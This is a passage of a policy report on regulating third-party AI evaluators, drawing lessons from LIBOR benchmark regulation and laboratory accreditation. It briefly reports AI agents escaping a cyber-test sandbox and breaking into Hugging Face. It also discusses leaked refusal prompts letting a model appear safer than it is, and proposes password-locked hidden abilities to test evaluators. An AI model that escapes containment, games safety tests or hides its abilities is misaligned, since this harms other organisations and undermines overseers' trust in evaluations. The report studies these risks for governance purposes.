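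Several substitutes exist, though none is perfect. The developer could limit the release to trusted partners, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, or assume the worst about the model's abilities and apply its own strictest safeguards. Other evaluators could run tests on Hawk, which METR has made freely available. SecureBio's secret questions would be harder to replace, because only a few specialists know enough niche biology to write comparable ones.

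A corrupted test suite could do more damage than an outage, because people would notice an outage on the first day but might rely on false scores for months. The effect depends on the test. If SecureBio's biology questions leaked into training data, models would look more capable than they were, and developers might add safeguards they didn't need. If the prompts for testing refusals leaked, a developer could make its model look safer than it was by training it to refuse those prompts. Tampering with the scoring software could push the results in either direction.

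If several developers and a government agency used the same suite, the error would also affect all of them, and each would have to identify the decisions that relied on the suite and retest the models involved. A company can add protections to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. SecureBio's canary strings and holdout tasks make this kind of failure easier to detect, and because it used seven benchmarks on GPT-5.6 Sol, a single bad benchmark would not have decided the overall result.

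An outage in AI evaluation today would be costly for a few companies and worrying for some officials, but it would be hard to call debilitating for a whole country. It wouldn't cause a blackout, as a substation failure can. A corrupted test suite would come closer to being debilitating, especially if it hid a model's ability to help with a biological or cyber attack, although the harm would still require someone to misuse the model and its other safeguards to fail.

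Regulation could change this assessment. If a law barred developers from releasing any model without a licensed evaluator's approval, a 60-day outage would stop every release the law covered. Evaluators would become more critical because the law would have removed the substitutes.

### Is there a governance gap, and would coordination help?

Evaluation does better on the third part of the test. The rules in California, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act deal mainly with competence, conflicts of interest, access and reporting. They deal much less with continuity, such as who would take over an evaluator's work or who must warn other users when a test leaks.

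Weak security during testing can also cause harm directly. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation escaped their sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They carried out 17,600 actions over about four and a half days, according to SC Media. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in, and OpenAI realized only five days later that its own test was the cause, Taylor writes. The incident is a good argument for security standards for computing environments used to test dangerous capabilities. But OpenAI was running the evaluation itself, so standards that applied only to independent evaluators would not have covered it.

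A gap alone may not persuade officials to create a sector. The department recommended considering space and the bioeconomy, but President Biden's 2024 memorandum on critical infrastructure added neither. Officials explained that space was already part of many sectors and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*. Officials could raise both objections to evaluators, which already resemble information technology companies and face many of the same cyber threats. The harm from leaking a secret test is more distinctive, but it is a narrow basis for creating a sector.

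On the fourth part, evaluators could usefully warn one another about leaked questions, attempts to steal data and ways that models escape test environments. Nondisclosure agreements with developers make some of these conversations difficult. One question in the department's framework, however, is whether the members need more than their existing forums, and evaluators already have the AI Evaluator Forum. Taylor adds that the federal effort he helped build launched with a consortium of more than 200 organizations, which worked well. The government's own testers lacked money and access to the developers, and a critical infrastructure designation would not necessarily provide either.

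The government's ability to coordinate has also weakened. In March 2025, the Trump administration abolished the council that had let companies discuss threats with officials in confidence. The oil and gas industry stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the federal government, according to the think tank FDD (2026). A replacement, ANCHOR-CI, followed in July 2026, but Smart Cities Dive reports that it lacks the old council's liability protections. CISA has nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, and the administration has proposed cutting another 867 positions, according to MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny*. Evaluators would join this partnership while the government is still rebuilding it.

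AI evaluation does not currently qualify as a separate sector under this framework, because it is doubtful that evaluation forms a coherent sector and losing it probably would not have debilitating effects.

### What designation would change

ARI's August 2026 paper comes closest to proposing that evaluators be designated. It calls on the president to designate the whole AI industry, which it divides into four components. The first includes "evaluation and alignment systems" alongside model design, training and model weights. The other three cover data centers, chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers.

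ARI bases its case on threats to these other parts of the industry. It cites Iran's March 2026 attack on Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, the theft of model weights, and the danger that a flaw in one of a few foundation models could spread to everything built on it. Evaluation systems are on the list because developers and research organizations use them to make AI. The paper does not separately argue that losing independent evaluators would be debilitating.

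A designation would begin with a lead agency, and Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the ARI report, told CyberScoop that CISA made the most sense. According to the Department of Homeland Security, a lead agency assesses the sector's risks, acts as its daily contact with the government, helps share threat information, supports the response to incidents and contributes to emergency planning. CyberScoop reports that designated industries can also get cybersecurity software, help with incidents and real-time threat intelligence, often for free. These services might be the most valuable part of designation for a small nonprofit that holds secrets of interest to foreign spies.

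Security baselines are less certain. Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's National Risk Management Center from 2018 to 2022, explains that a lead agency can recommend security measures to its sector but has limited power to require them, and that this power mostly doesn't come from the designation (Kolasky 2025, in *Examining Critical Infrastructure Definitions and Priorities*). Electric utilities, for example, have binding reliability rules because a separate energy law provides for them. ARI therefore asks Congress to give the government power to set baselines for AI infrastructure, in addition to the president's designation.

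A 2022 law should eventually make incident reporting compulsory across all the sectors. It will require covered organizations to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The rule implementing it was still under White House review on November 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027 and exempt most small businesses, which might include many evaluators. The rule covers only cyber incidents, so an evaluator might have to report that a hacker stole its questions, but not that the questions measured the wrong thing.

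This package includes no check on an evaluator's quality. The lead agency would not review its methods, look into its funding or protect its right to publish a bad result. An evaluator with poor tests and a close relationship with its largest client could receive the same threat briefings as a careful one. Customers might also mistake the designation for a government endorsement.

### Has the label lost its meaning?

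Some critics think the term "critical infrastructure" has become so broad that adding another industry would achieve little. A brief from the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, concluded that "nearly anything and everything" can count. Moteff, Copeland and Fischer (2003), in *Critical Infrastructures*, warned Congress that a "fluid definition" could complicate policy. The government's first attempt at a national list grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 and included petting zoos and water parks, according to the Congressional Research Service. During the COVID-19 pandemic, CISA's list of essential infrastructure workers grew until it covered about 80% of US workers, according to Kolasky. CISA estimated that its proposed cyber incident reporting rule would apply to around 316,000 organizations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New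 Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

Officials have responded by making shorter lists within the broad category. One confidential list of organizations where a cyber incident could have catastrophic effects contained about 500 entities in 2024, according to Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo* (2024). CISA's acting director has said the agency is now concentrating on "crown jewels" (GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*). Kolasky would prioritize whatever supports five "lifeline functions": communications, energy, transportation, water, and cloud computing and data management. He would measure importance by how much service an organization provides and how many others rely on it.

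Evaluators could probably qualify under the broad definition, but they would share the status with hundreds of thousands of other organizations. They would struggle to get onto the shorter lists, which bring more attention and resources. An evaluator would have to show that, without its work, a dangerous model would be released and nobody else would have caught the problem. That is harder to show than how many homes would lose electricity if a power company failed.

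### Singling out firms instead of sectors

Financial regulators have taken a narrower approach. They identify particular firms whose failure would threaten the financial system and give those firms extra duties. The table compares three such regimes.

| Regime | Who designates? | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), critical technology providers | European financial supervisory authorities | A large failure would have a systemic effect on financial services; important institutions rely on the provider for critical functions; it is hard to replace | Provide information, accept inspections, respond to recommendations and pay for oversight |
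| UK critical third parties | Treasury | Failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it | Map dependencies, test responses to severe disruption, report incidents and assess their own compliance |
| US systemically important financial market utilities, including clearing houses | Financial Stability Oversight Council | Failure or disruption could spread serious credit or liquidity problems and threaten financial stability | Meet risk management standards, undergo annual examinations and give advance notice of material changes |

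DORA has applied since January 2025. That November, supervisors published a first list of 19 critical providers, including Amazon's cloud business and Accenture. Accenture's AI business also tests models inside Anthropic, but supervisors designated Accenture for its services to financial firms.

The European and British rules mostly aim to keep a service running through a disruption. The American rules regulate more of how a firm does its main job. A clearing house stands between buyers and sellers and takes on the risk that one of them can't pay, so regulators set standards for its collateral, financial resources and governance. In return, it may be able to borrow from the Federal Reserve in an emergency. These rules show that a regime for critical firms can cover competence as well as continuity if the law lets a regulator examine both.

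This approach suits AI evaluation better than designating the whole sector would, because a few organizations do much of the external evaluation. DORA is especially relevant because it considers whether a provider can be replaced. An evaluator might qualify if several frontier developers relied on its tests for release decisions and nobody could replace those tests within a normal release cycle. SecureBio's protected biology tests could plausibly meet that standard even if METR's open-source platform did not. EU financial law similarly singles out individual measurements, which it designates as critical benchmarks.

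Regulators would first need to know who depends on which evaluators. Under DORA, banks and other financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, which supervisors use to identify providers that many firms share. No comparable register appears to exist for AI evaluations. A government could start one by asking frontier developers which outside tests informed each release, who ran them and what the developer would have done without them.

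## What happened when financial benchmarks were regulated as critical?

In finance, a benchmark is a published rate or index that people use to calculate what they owe under a contract, what an investment is worth or how well a fund has performed. A critical benchmark is so widely used that its failure would threaten markets, and its producer has extra legal duties. European lawmakers created this category largely because of LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another.

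### How banks manipulated LIBOR

Banks in London had lent to one another for centuries without a standard rate until the British Bankers' Association, their trade body, launched LIBOR in 1986. It did so because traders were making much more use of futures contracts to protect against changes in interest rates and needed a common rate to settle those contracts, according to IFLR's *The future of financial benchmarks*. Lenders later used LIBOR in business loans and mortgages too, and by 2012 contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on it.

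Each working day, a panel of banks estimated the rates at which they could borrow from other banks. To limit any one bank's influence, the calculation dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest. This made manipulation harder but didn't prevent it. If 16 banks submitted rates 0.01 percentage points apart, from 2.41% to 2.56%, the average without the top four and bottom four would be 2.485%. If the bank at 2.52% submitted 2.40% instead, its figure would be dropped, but the 2.44% estimate would move into the middle group and the average would fall to 2.475%. On a contract paying three months' interest on $10 billion, that difference is worth $250,000.

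A bank could gain from submitting a false estimate of its borrowing costs because its own traders held contracts tied to LIBOR. During the 2008 financial crisis, banks also wanted to report low costs, since a high figure suggested that other banks doubted they could repay. False estimates were hard to disprove because few actual loans lay behind them. KPMG's *Future of UK benchmarks regulation* (2026) identifies this lack of transaction data as LIBOR's structural weakness.

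In 2008, journalists noticed that some banks reported borrowing costs that seemed too low given the price of insurance against their default. Japan's financial regulator did not act against Citigroup and UBS units until December 2011, and American and British regulators did not fine Barclays until June 2012. By February 2013, American and British regulators had fined three banks more than $2.6 billion in total, according to *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013) by IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators. IOSCO noted that its members commonly lacked explicit powers over benchmark misconduct and had brought these cases under their general powers. In April 2013, it became a crime in Britain to make false or misleading statements in setting LIBOR.

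### The IOSCO principles

IOSCO responded with 19 principles in four groups. The governance principles make the administrator, the organization that produces a benchmark, responsible for the whole process, including work done by contractors. Staff pay should not depend on the benchmark's level. An oversight body should challenge the administrator's decisions, and if the administrator's owners have a conflict of interest, that body should be independent and include contributors and users.

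The principles on quality address estimates that are not based on actual loans. A benchmark should be based on real transactions between independent parties, and its administrator should regularly check whether the underlying market is still active enough to support it. The administrator should also publish the order in which it relies on different kinds of data, with completed trades generally ranking above expert judgment.

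Under the methodology principles, administrators should publish their methods and the benchmark's known limitations, explain any material change in advance, and plan for the possibility that the benchmark will end. For accountability, they should have a complaints process, undergo periodic audits, and keep records for five years.

IOSCO made two concessions to the industry. According to IFLR, it placed responsibility on administrators alone because many respondents warned that liability would drive contributors away. It also dropped the idea that outsiders should be able to recalculate a published benchmark, which index companies feared would expose proprietary information.

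IOSCO's principles were recommendations, and administrators reported on their own compliance. IOSCO reviewed LIBOR and two similar rates in 2014 and found good progress on governance but more work to do on methodology and design, according to Mondo Visione. An administrator can set up an oversight committee within months, but it can't increase the lending between banks that these rates are meant to reflect.

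### The European tiers and emergency powers

Britain extended its LIBOR rules to seven more benchmarks, according to the government's *Fair and Effective Markets Review's benchmarks to bring into UK regulatory scope*. The EU's 2016 Benchmarks Regulation went much further, covering nearly every financial benchmark and setting three levels of obligation. According to EU Monitor, the main test was the value of the contracts and funds using a benchmark, which made it "significant" at €50 billion and "critical" at €500 billion. Benchmarks below both levels were "non-significant" and had lighter rules. A benchmark below €500 billion could still qualify as critical, for example if it had few substitutes and its loss would do serious harm. The European Commission classified EURIBOR, the euro's counterpart to LIBOR, as critical.

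The critical label gave regulators emergency powers, which Britain kept when it left the EU. HM Treasury's *Future regulatory regime for benchmarks and benchmark administrators* (2025) describes them. If the administrator of a critical benchmark wants to stop publishing it, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order it to continue. The FCA can also compel the banks and other firms it supervises to contribute data. Without that power, if a few banks left, the panel of contributors could become too small to produce a credible rate, and the remaining banks would have more reason to leave.

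Other powers help the regulator retire a benchmark. The FCA can change how the administrator calculates it, bar firms from using it in new contracts, or declare it permanently unrepresentative of its market. The declaration bans supervised firms from using the benchmark, though the FCA can make exceptions for existing contracts.

Administrators of critical benchmarks must hold enough money to cover six months of operating costs. But firms that use benchmarks told the FCA that they could cope with a benchmark ending if given 12 months' notice. An administrator in financial trouble could therefore run out of money before its users had switched to another benchmark.

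### How LIBOR ended

Regulators could compel banks to submit estimates, but doing so could not replace the missing loans, so they moved the market to rates based on transactions. SONIA, which measures what banks pay to borrow sterling overnight, replaced sterling LIBOR. Unlike SONIA, LIBOR had fixed the cost of borrowing for several months in advance and included a premium for the risk that a bank would fail, so firms had to adjust old contracts to avoid making one side richer.

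Banks stopped submitting estimates for most versions of LIBOR at the end of 2021 and for the last dollar versions in June 2023. For contracts that were too hard to change in time, the FCA required the administrator to publish a "synthetic" LIBOR, calculated by formula from the replacement rates. The last synthetic version ended in September 2024. HM Treasury considers the emergency powers "instrumental" in the orderly transition, although it took 12 years from the Barclays fines to retire the rate completely.

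### Why Europe and Britain narrowed their rules

While the EU law was still a proposal, market participants warned that its new duties would shrink the pool of contributors and make the business unattractive for small administrators (Risk.net's *Post-Libor squeeze could stifle benchmarks, industry warns*). It is hard to tell how far this happened. The Treasury counted about 45 administrators in Britain in 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many had left or never started because of the rules.

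The EU has since exempted most smaller benchmarks. Under the current text on EUR-Lex, most of the regulation applies only to critical benchmarks, significant benchmarks and two categories of climate benchmark. According to the Treasury, this left Britain as the only jurisdiction regulating every benchmark produced within its borders from January 2026.

On December 17, 2025, the Treasury proposed to replace the British regulation with a Specified Authorised Benchmarks Regime. The existing rules covered millions of benchmarks, and the Treasury argued that they imposed burdens out of proportion to the risks. They also put British administrators at a disadvantage, because the rules for overseas benchmarks had never come into force and British firms could use foreign benchmarks that faced much lighter regulation. The Treasury estimated that its plan could cut the number of regulated administrators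 by up to 80–90%, leaving about five to nine.

Under the plan, the Treasury would designate benchmarks on the FCA's advice, without the €50 billion and €500 billion thresholds. Administrators had complained that it was difficult to calculate how much their benchmarks were used. The proposed criteria are whether users could switch to an alternative, and what harm would follow if the benchmark ended without enough notice or was based on unreliable data. The Treasury could also designate an administrator whose benchmarks mattered only in combination. Some administrators wanted to opt in to regulation to signal quality to their clients, but the Treasury refused because it wanted the regime to cover only systemic risks.

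Trade bodies for lending and derivatives broadly supported the plan, although LMA (2026), which represents the loan market, warned of ambiguity and sudden "cliff-edge" effects. The commodity traders' association CMCE (2026) objected that purely qualitative criteria would create uncertainty. KPMG warned that designating benchmarks by their present importance could miss a risky new one until many people already relied on it. It also expected users to spend more on their own checks of unregulated benchmarks, offsetting some of the savings.

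RecoupIQ's *Treasury narrows 2018 benchmark rules, contracts need a check* (2026), an article from a credit-checking service, reports that the government confirmed the new regime on November 26, 2026. Investment Week's *Nine in ten benchmark administrators set to fall outside of FCA's remit* also reports that the government will go ahead with it. The FCA still has to write the detailed rules. In March, the derivatives association ISDA (2026) reported that the FCA had not set a date for consulting on them.

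Britain's 2025 plan would regulate fewer benchmarks but keep emergency powers over the few whose failure could do widespread damage. It would also adapt those powers to kinds of benchmark that, unlike LIBOR, don't depend on contributors. This experience counts against licensing every AI leaderboard, but it supports closer supervision of a few important tests.

### Would the same duties work for AI tests?

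The roles in financial benchmarks have rough equivalents in AI.

| Role | LIBOR | AI leaderboard | Safety test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Bank that submits an estimate | Developer that supplies a model or reports its score | Developer that supplies the model, settings and access |
| Administrator | At first, the British Bankers' Association | Organization that runs the ranking | Evaluator that maintains and scores the tests |
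| User | Borrowers, lenders and traders | Customers choosing a model | Developers and officials making release decisions |

Like a LIBOR bank, an AI developer contributes to a measurement and gains from the result. It could bias the result by supplying a version of its model tuned for the test, or by publishing only its best score. But an evaluator with access to the model can run the test itself, whereas LIBOR's administrator had few loans to check a bank's estimate against. IOSCO's ranking of data suggests that leaderboard administrators should prefer results they obtained from the released model to scores the developer reported.

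The rules on conflicts of interest carry over most directly to AI evaluators. A leaderboard's staff should not earn more when a particular model does well. An investor with shares in a leaderboard and one of the developers it ranks would have the kind of ownership conflict that IOSCO wants benchmark administrators to disclose and manage.

**Change control** matters at least as much for AI as for finance. If SecureBio had changed World-Class Bio's questions or grading rubric between testing OpenAI's previous flagship and GPT-5.6 Sol, the change could have caused some of the newer model's nine-point gain. An administrator could number each version of its test, announce material changes, and run the old and new versions on the same model to measure the revision's effect.

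**Continuity** rules would need a different timetable for AI evaluations. LIBOR was written into contracts that lasted for decades, so a sudden end would have left people unsure what they owed. An AI score usually informs a decision about one model. Twelve months' notice would cover two releases for a developer that ships every six months, and the test might be too easy for new models by then. An evaluator could instead promise to keep an important test available until it has run the old and new tests side by side for one release. Developers could also write a fallback into their safety frameworks, as lenders now do in loan contracts, stating what they will do if a test becomes unavailable or unreliable.

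An AI regulator might also want the power to compel contributions, by requiring developers to provide models for testing. This could work better than it did for LIBOR, because the evaluator would have an actual model to observe. Deciding which tests to designate as critical would be harder, because the regulator couldn't measure a safety test's importance by the total value of contracts tied to it. It would have to use qualitative criteria like the Treasury's. KPMG's concern about new benchmarks is also stronger for AI, since a test can become influential within months.

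The analogy is weakest when it comes to published methods. Publishing today's SONIA rate and how the Bank of England calculates it doesn't make tomorrow's rate less accurate, but a biology test for AI models loses its value once its questions leak. An evaluator can still publish what the test covers, how it grades answers, how many times it runs the model and how it corrects errors, while keeping the questions secret. IOSCO set a useful precedent by not requiring enough disclosure for outsiders to recalculate a benchmark. Since outsiders couldn't check the questions, someone bound by confidentiality would have to inspect them.

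Secrecy also affects when a regulator should force a measurement to continue. Synthetic LIBOR was useful to people with old contracts because both sides needed an agreed number, even if it no longer measured bank borrowing. A leaked safety test has no such use, and if a regulator ordered an evaluator to keep running it, officials and customers might go on trusting models that had learned the answers. For AI, the power to declare a measurement unrepresentative would be more valuable than the power to force it to continue. It should come with a requirement that the administrator report a suspected leak at once and tell users which past results it may have affected.

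## How are testing laboratories and certifiers kept competent?

Testing laboratories work within a chain of organizations that check one another, whereas financial benchmark rules put most duties on one administrator. The chain lets a buyer in Japan rely on a German laboratory's test result without knowing anything about the laboratory.

### The chain behind a test result

Suppose a laboratory measures the lead in a town's drinking water. To know how much lead its instrument's signal represents, the laboratory calibrates the instrument against materials with a known lead content. A national measurement institute, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the United States, maintains the country's measurement references and supplies materials whose lead content it has measured very precisely. The laboratory uses these materials or others that a supplier has compared with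 them.

The laboratory then has to meet ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditor visits, watches the staff work and accredits the laboratory for particular tests, so it might be approved to test for lead but not for bacteria. The accreditor has to meet another standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and accreditors from other countries check that it does. Those that pass can join a mutual recognition arrangement, in which each member treats the others' accreditations as equivalent to its own.

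Two international bodies ran separate recognition arrangements for laboratories and certifiers until January 1, 2026, when Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) replaced both with a single arrangement. The British accreditor UKAS describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". According to ISO, the standards organization, countries can accept one another's test reports without retesting the product.

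Four requirements in ISO/IEC 17025 matter for AI. First, a laboratory must use validated methods, which means it has evidence that each method works for its purpose. A laboratory testing water for lead, for example, needs evidence that other metals don't distort the reading. Second, it must work out the uncertainty of its results. If the legal limit for lead is 10 units and the laboratory measures 9.5, give or take 1, it can't be confident that the water passes.

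A testing laboratory's results must be traceable. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines traceability as an unbroken chain of calibrations to recognized standards, with an uncertainty at each stage. The laboratory must also be impartial. It has to look for threats to its impartiality and keep commercial or financial pressure from affecting its results, even if the product's maker is paying for the test.

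An AI evaluator could meet some of these demands today. SecureBio ran GPT-5.6 Sol on World-Class Bio at least ten times, which helps it estimate how much the score varies by chance. An evaluator can also record the model version, prompts, tools and scoring rules behind each result. Traceability is much harder, because no measurement institute holds a reference model with a known, agreed level of ability to help with biological misuse. Nobody can convert a score of 68% on one test into a standard unit of danger.

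### A proficiency test, worked through

Accreditors inspect a laboratory's paperwork and equipment. They also expect it to take part in proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure the same item and an organizer compares their results. ISO/IEC 17043 sets the requirements for these organizers.

The organizer needs an agreed value for the item, which might come from a measurement institute, from how the organizer prepared the item, or from the participants' own results. It also decides how much spread between competent laboratories is acceptable. It then calculates each laboratory's z-score, which is the difference between the laboratory's result and the agreed value, divided by the allowed spread.

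If the agreed value is 63, the allowed spread is 5 and a laboratory reports 78, its z-score is (78 − 63) / 5 = 3. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. A score more than 2 but less than 3 from zero, in either direction, is a warning, and a score 3 or more from zero requires action. The laboratory would have to find the cause, fix it and consider whether the same fault affected results it had already sent to customers. A laboratory that keeps failing can lose its accreditation for that test.

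An AI version would need to give every participant an identical model. The simplest choice is a model that anyone can download, because a developer could update a model on its own servers between one evaluator's test and the next. The organizer would also need questions that neither the model nor the evaluators had seen, and would need to set the allowed spread of results before any came in.

The organizer would then have to decide how much freedom to give participants. If everyone uses the same prompts, tools and number of attempts, their scores should agree, and a score of 78 when the agreed score is 63 probably means that something went wrong. But much of an evaluator's skill lies in getting the best performance out of a model, so if participants can choose their own prompts, the one that reports 78 may be better at its job. The organizer could run both kinds of test. For the open-ended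 kind, it could train a model to hide an ability unless the user enters a password, and then see which evaluators find the ability without the password. The organizer would already know the right answer, so it wouldn't need to average the participants' scores.

Kalkar and colleagues recommend proficiency tests for individual AI evaluators under ISO/IEC 17043. They suggest mixing some tests into routine work without telling the evaluators, as some forensic laboratories do, because people may take more care when they know they are being tested.

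### What happened when national AI institutes compared results

Government AI institutes have already run something similar. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on a public set of grade-school math problems, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). Their results differed by more than five percentage points. The institutes shared their code and logs, and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and used different software to extract the final answer from each. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

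The exercise had no agreed value or pass mark, but its scores can illustrate how a proficiency test would have treated Singapore's first result. If the agreed value were the average of the three final scores, 95.8%, and the allowed spread were two points, Singapore's z-score would have been (89.9 − 95.8) / 2, or about −3, on the border between a warning and a call for action. With an allowed spread of four points, it would have been about −1.5, which is satisfactory. An organizer that chose the spread after seeing the results could therefore pass or fail almost any participant.

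The American and British institutes gave margins of only about half a point for their scores. Repeating a test or adding questions can shrink such a margin, but it can't reveal a fault in the evaluator's software. Laboratory scientists therefore measure variation within and between laboratories separately. *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026) describes ISO 5725, a series of standards for doing this. An AI evaluator that reports only the variation between its own runs may greatly understate how far another competent evaluator's score could differ from its own.

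On a reading-comprehension test, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The American institute put more work into its instructions and scored the model at 82.7, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. None of these figures was necessarily wrong, but a developer required to add safeguards above a score of 80 would have had to add them only if it had hired the American institute.

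The network ran two further exercises in 2025. Singapore ran the main tests in the multilingual exercise, so that exercise could not show whether several institutes would independently reach the same result. In part of the exercise on AI agents, Britain, the EU and Australia ran the same cybersecurity tests on two open models (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026).

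That exercise revealed faults in the test itself. One task gave the agent the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. On one of the two benchmarks, the institutes found signs of problems in the computing environment, such as missing files or unavailable services, in the records of 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Seah and colleagues caution that the tasks were still solvable, so these problems did not necessarily cause all the failures. A proficiency test with faulty tasks would penalize evaluators for the organizer's mistakes, so the organizer would have to check every task first.

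*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each institute's role in the three exercises and found no later published exercise. The lead institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the records don't show Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Taking part therefore doesn't show that an institute could carry out a full evaluation on its own. A proficiency test would have to require every participant to run the model.

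In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends that evaluators always score answers in a comparable way but vary their prompts when they want to find the most a model can do. It doesn't cover tests of agents or safeguards, two of the areas that matter most for frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as a priority for the network's next guidance.

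### Private laboratories with government recognition

Governments often let private organizations test products on their behalf. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires a nationally recognized testing laboratory (NRTL) to approve many kinds of workplace equipment, especially electrical equipment. Its earlier rules named two private organizations, Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual. In 1988, OSHA opened the work to any laboratory that met its criteria, and it now recognizes roughly 20.

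OSHA recognizes a laboratory for specific test standards at specific sites, initially for five years. The laboratory must have suitable equipment and trained staff, and it must be completely independent of the manufacturers and vendors whose products it tests and of the employers that must use approved equipment. It tests a sample of the product, lets the manufacturer use the laboratory's mark, and then inspects the factory to check that later units match the sample. OSHA audits the laboratories and can revoke their recognition.

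This program suits products with settled safety standards. A laboratory can test whether a power tool's insulation withstands a set voltage, and a second laboratory can repeat the test. A program for AI evaluators could likewise recognize each one only for specific kinds of tests, so that SecureBio might qualify for biology tests but not for tests of whether a model deceives its users. The equivalent of factory inspections would be checking that the model customers use is the one the evaluator tested.

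The European system gives private testers a more direct role in deciding what reaches the market. EU member states designate organizations, called notified bodies, to assess regulated products before their sale. If a product needs a notified body's certificate, the manufacturer can't legally sell it in the EU without one. Most notified bodies obtain accreditation before designation, and a European network peer-reviews the national accreditors, according to the German trade article *AI-Sicherheitszertifizierung*.

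Under the EU's AI Act, notified bodies that assess AI must be independent of the company that supplies the system, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. They also can't help design the systems they assess or offer consulting that would compromise their judgment. They remain fully responsible for any subcontractor's work and need enough expert staff of their own to judge it. A member state can restrict, suspend or withdraw a body's designation.

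A notified body can examine a system's training and test data and run its own tests. It can also demand access to the underlying model if other checks have proved insufficient. Its certificate lasts up to four or five years, depending on the type of system, but a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

Few AI systems will need this kind of assessment, as the table shows.

| Type of AI | Who assesses it before sale? | When do the rules apply? |
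|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The supplier, if it fully applies recognized EU standards; otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| Other stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit | The supplier | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | A notified body, if the product's own safety law requires one | August 2, 2028 |
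| General-purpose models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol | No notified body; the EU's AI Office can evaluate the model | Enforcement began on August 2, 2026 |

The dates reflect a 2026 amendment to the Act, which came into force on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. National Law Review reports that without the amendment, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would have applied from August 2, 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates and reports that the AI Office can now demand documents, order corrections and fine the developers of general-purpose models.

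The European Commission had sought the delay largely because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Late standards also increase the demand for notified bodies, because a supplier of face recognition can assess its own system only if it has recognized standards to apply.

Member states have been able to designate notified bodies under the AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission lists designations in a public database called NANDO. It is unclear how many they had designated by December 2026. Notified bodies for medical devices can also assess the AI inside those devices, once an authority has confirmed that they have the necessary expertise and independence.

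For frontier models, therefore, the EU has no equivalent of a notified body. Public evaluators elsewhere usually have even less power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions without a frontier developer. It found that almost none of their evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings.

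### Certifying the company instead of the model

A company can already obtain an accredited certificate for its work on AI, but the certificate covers only how the company manages that work. ISO/IEC 42001 describes an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to control its AI work. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the organizations that audit and certify these management systems. Accreditors use it to decide whether an auditor knows enough about AI and has spent enough time on the audit.

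Accreditors treat certifying management systems as a different job from testing. *Testing (excluding medical examinations)*, from the French accreditor Cofrac, lists separate standards for laboratories, organizers of proficiency tests and certifiers of management systems. An auditor working under ISO/IEC 42006 might check that OpenAI has a procedure for testing new models, that a named person is responsible for it and that staff follow it, but would not find out whether a model can help someone get past a DNA company's screening.

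A developer could hold a valid certificate and still release a dangerous model if its procedure relied on a poor test. The certificate would be more useful as part of the compliance audits in Illinois, where the auditor must also examine internal controls. Customers could easily mistake the certificate for a statement about the model, especially if the developer put it on the model's web page.

### When certifiers miss the problem

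The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to around 300,000 women worldwide. It had approval to use medical-grade silicone but filled many of the implants with a cheaper industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland, PIP's notified body, had certified the company's quality system since 1997. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, and a French court later sent PIP's founder to prison.

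The EU's highest court examined TÜV Rheinland's duties in 2017, in a case brought by a German patient. The certifier had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and had announced every visit. It had never had the implants tested or examined PIP's business records, which could have shown what silicone the company was buying. The court held that EU law had not imposed a general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. A notified body had to investigate further only once it had evidence that a device might not comply. Ruling on separate claims, a Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

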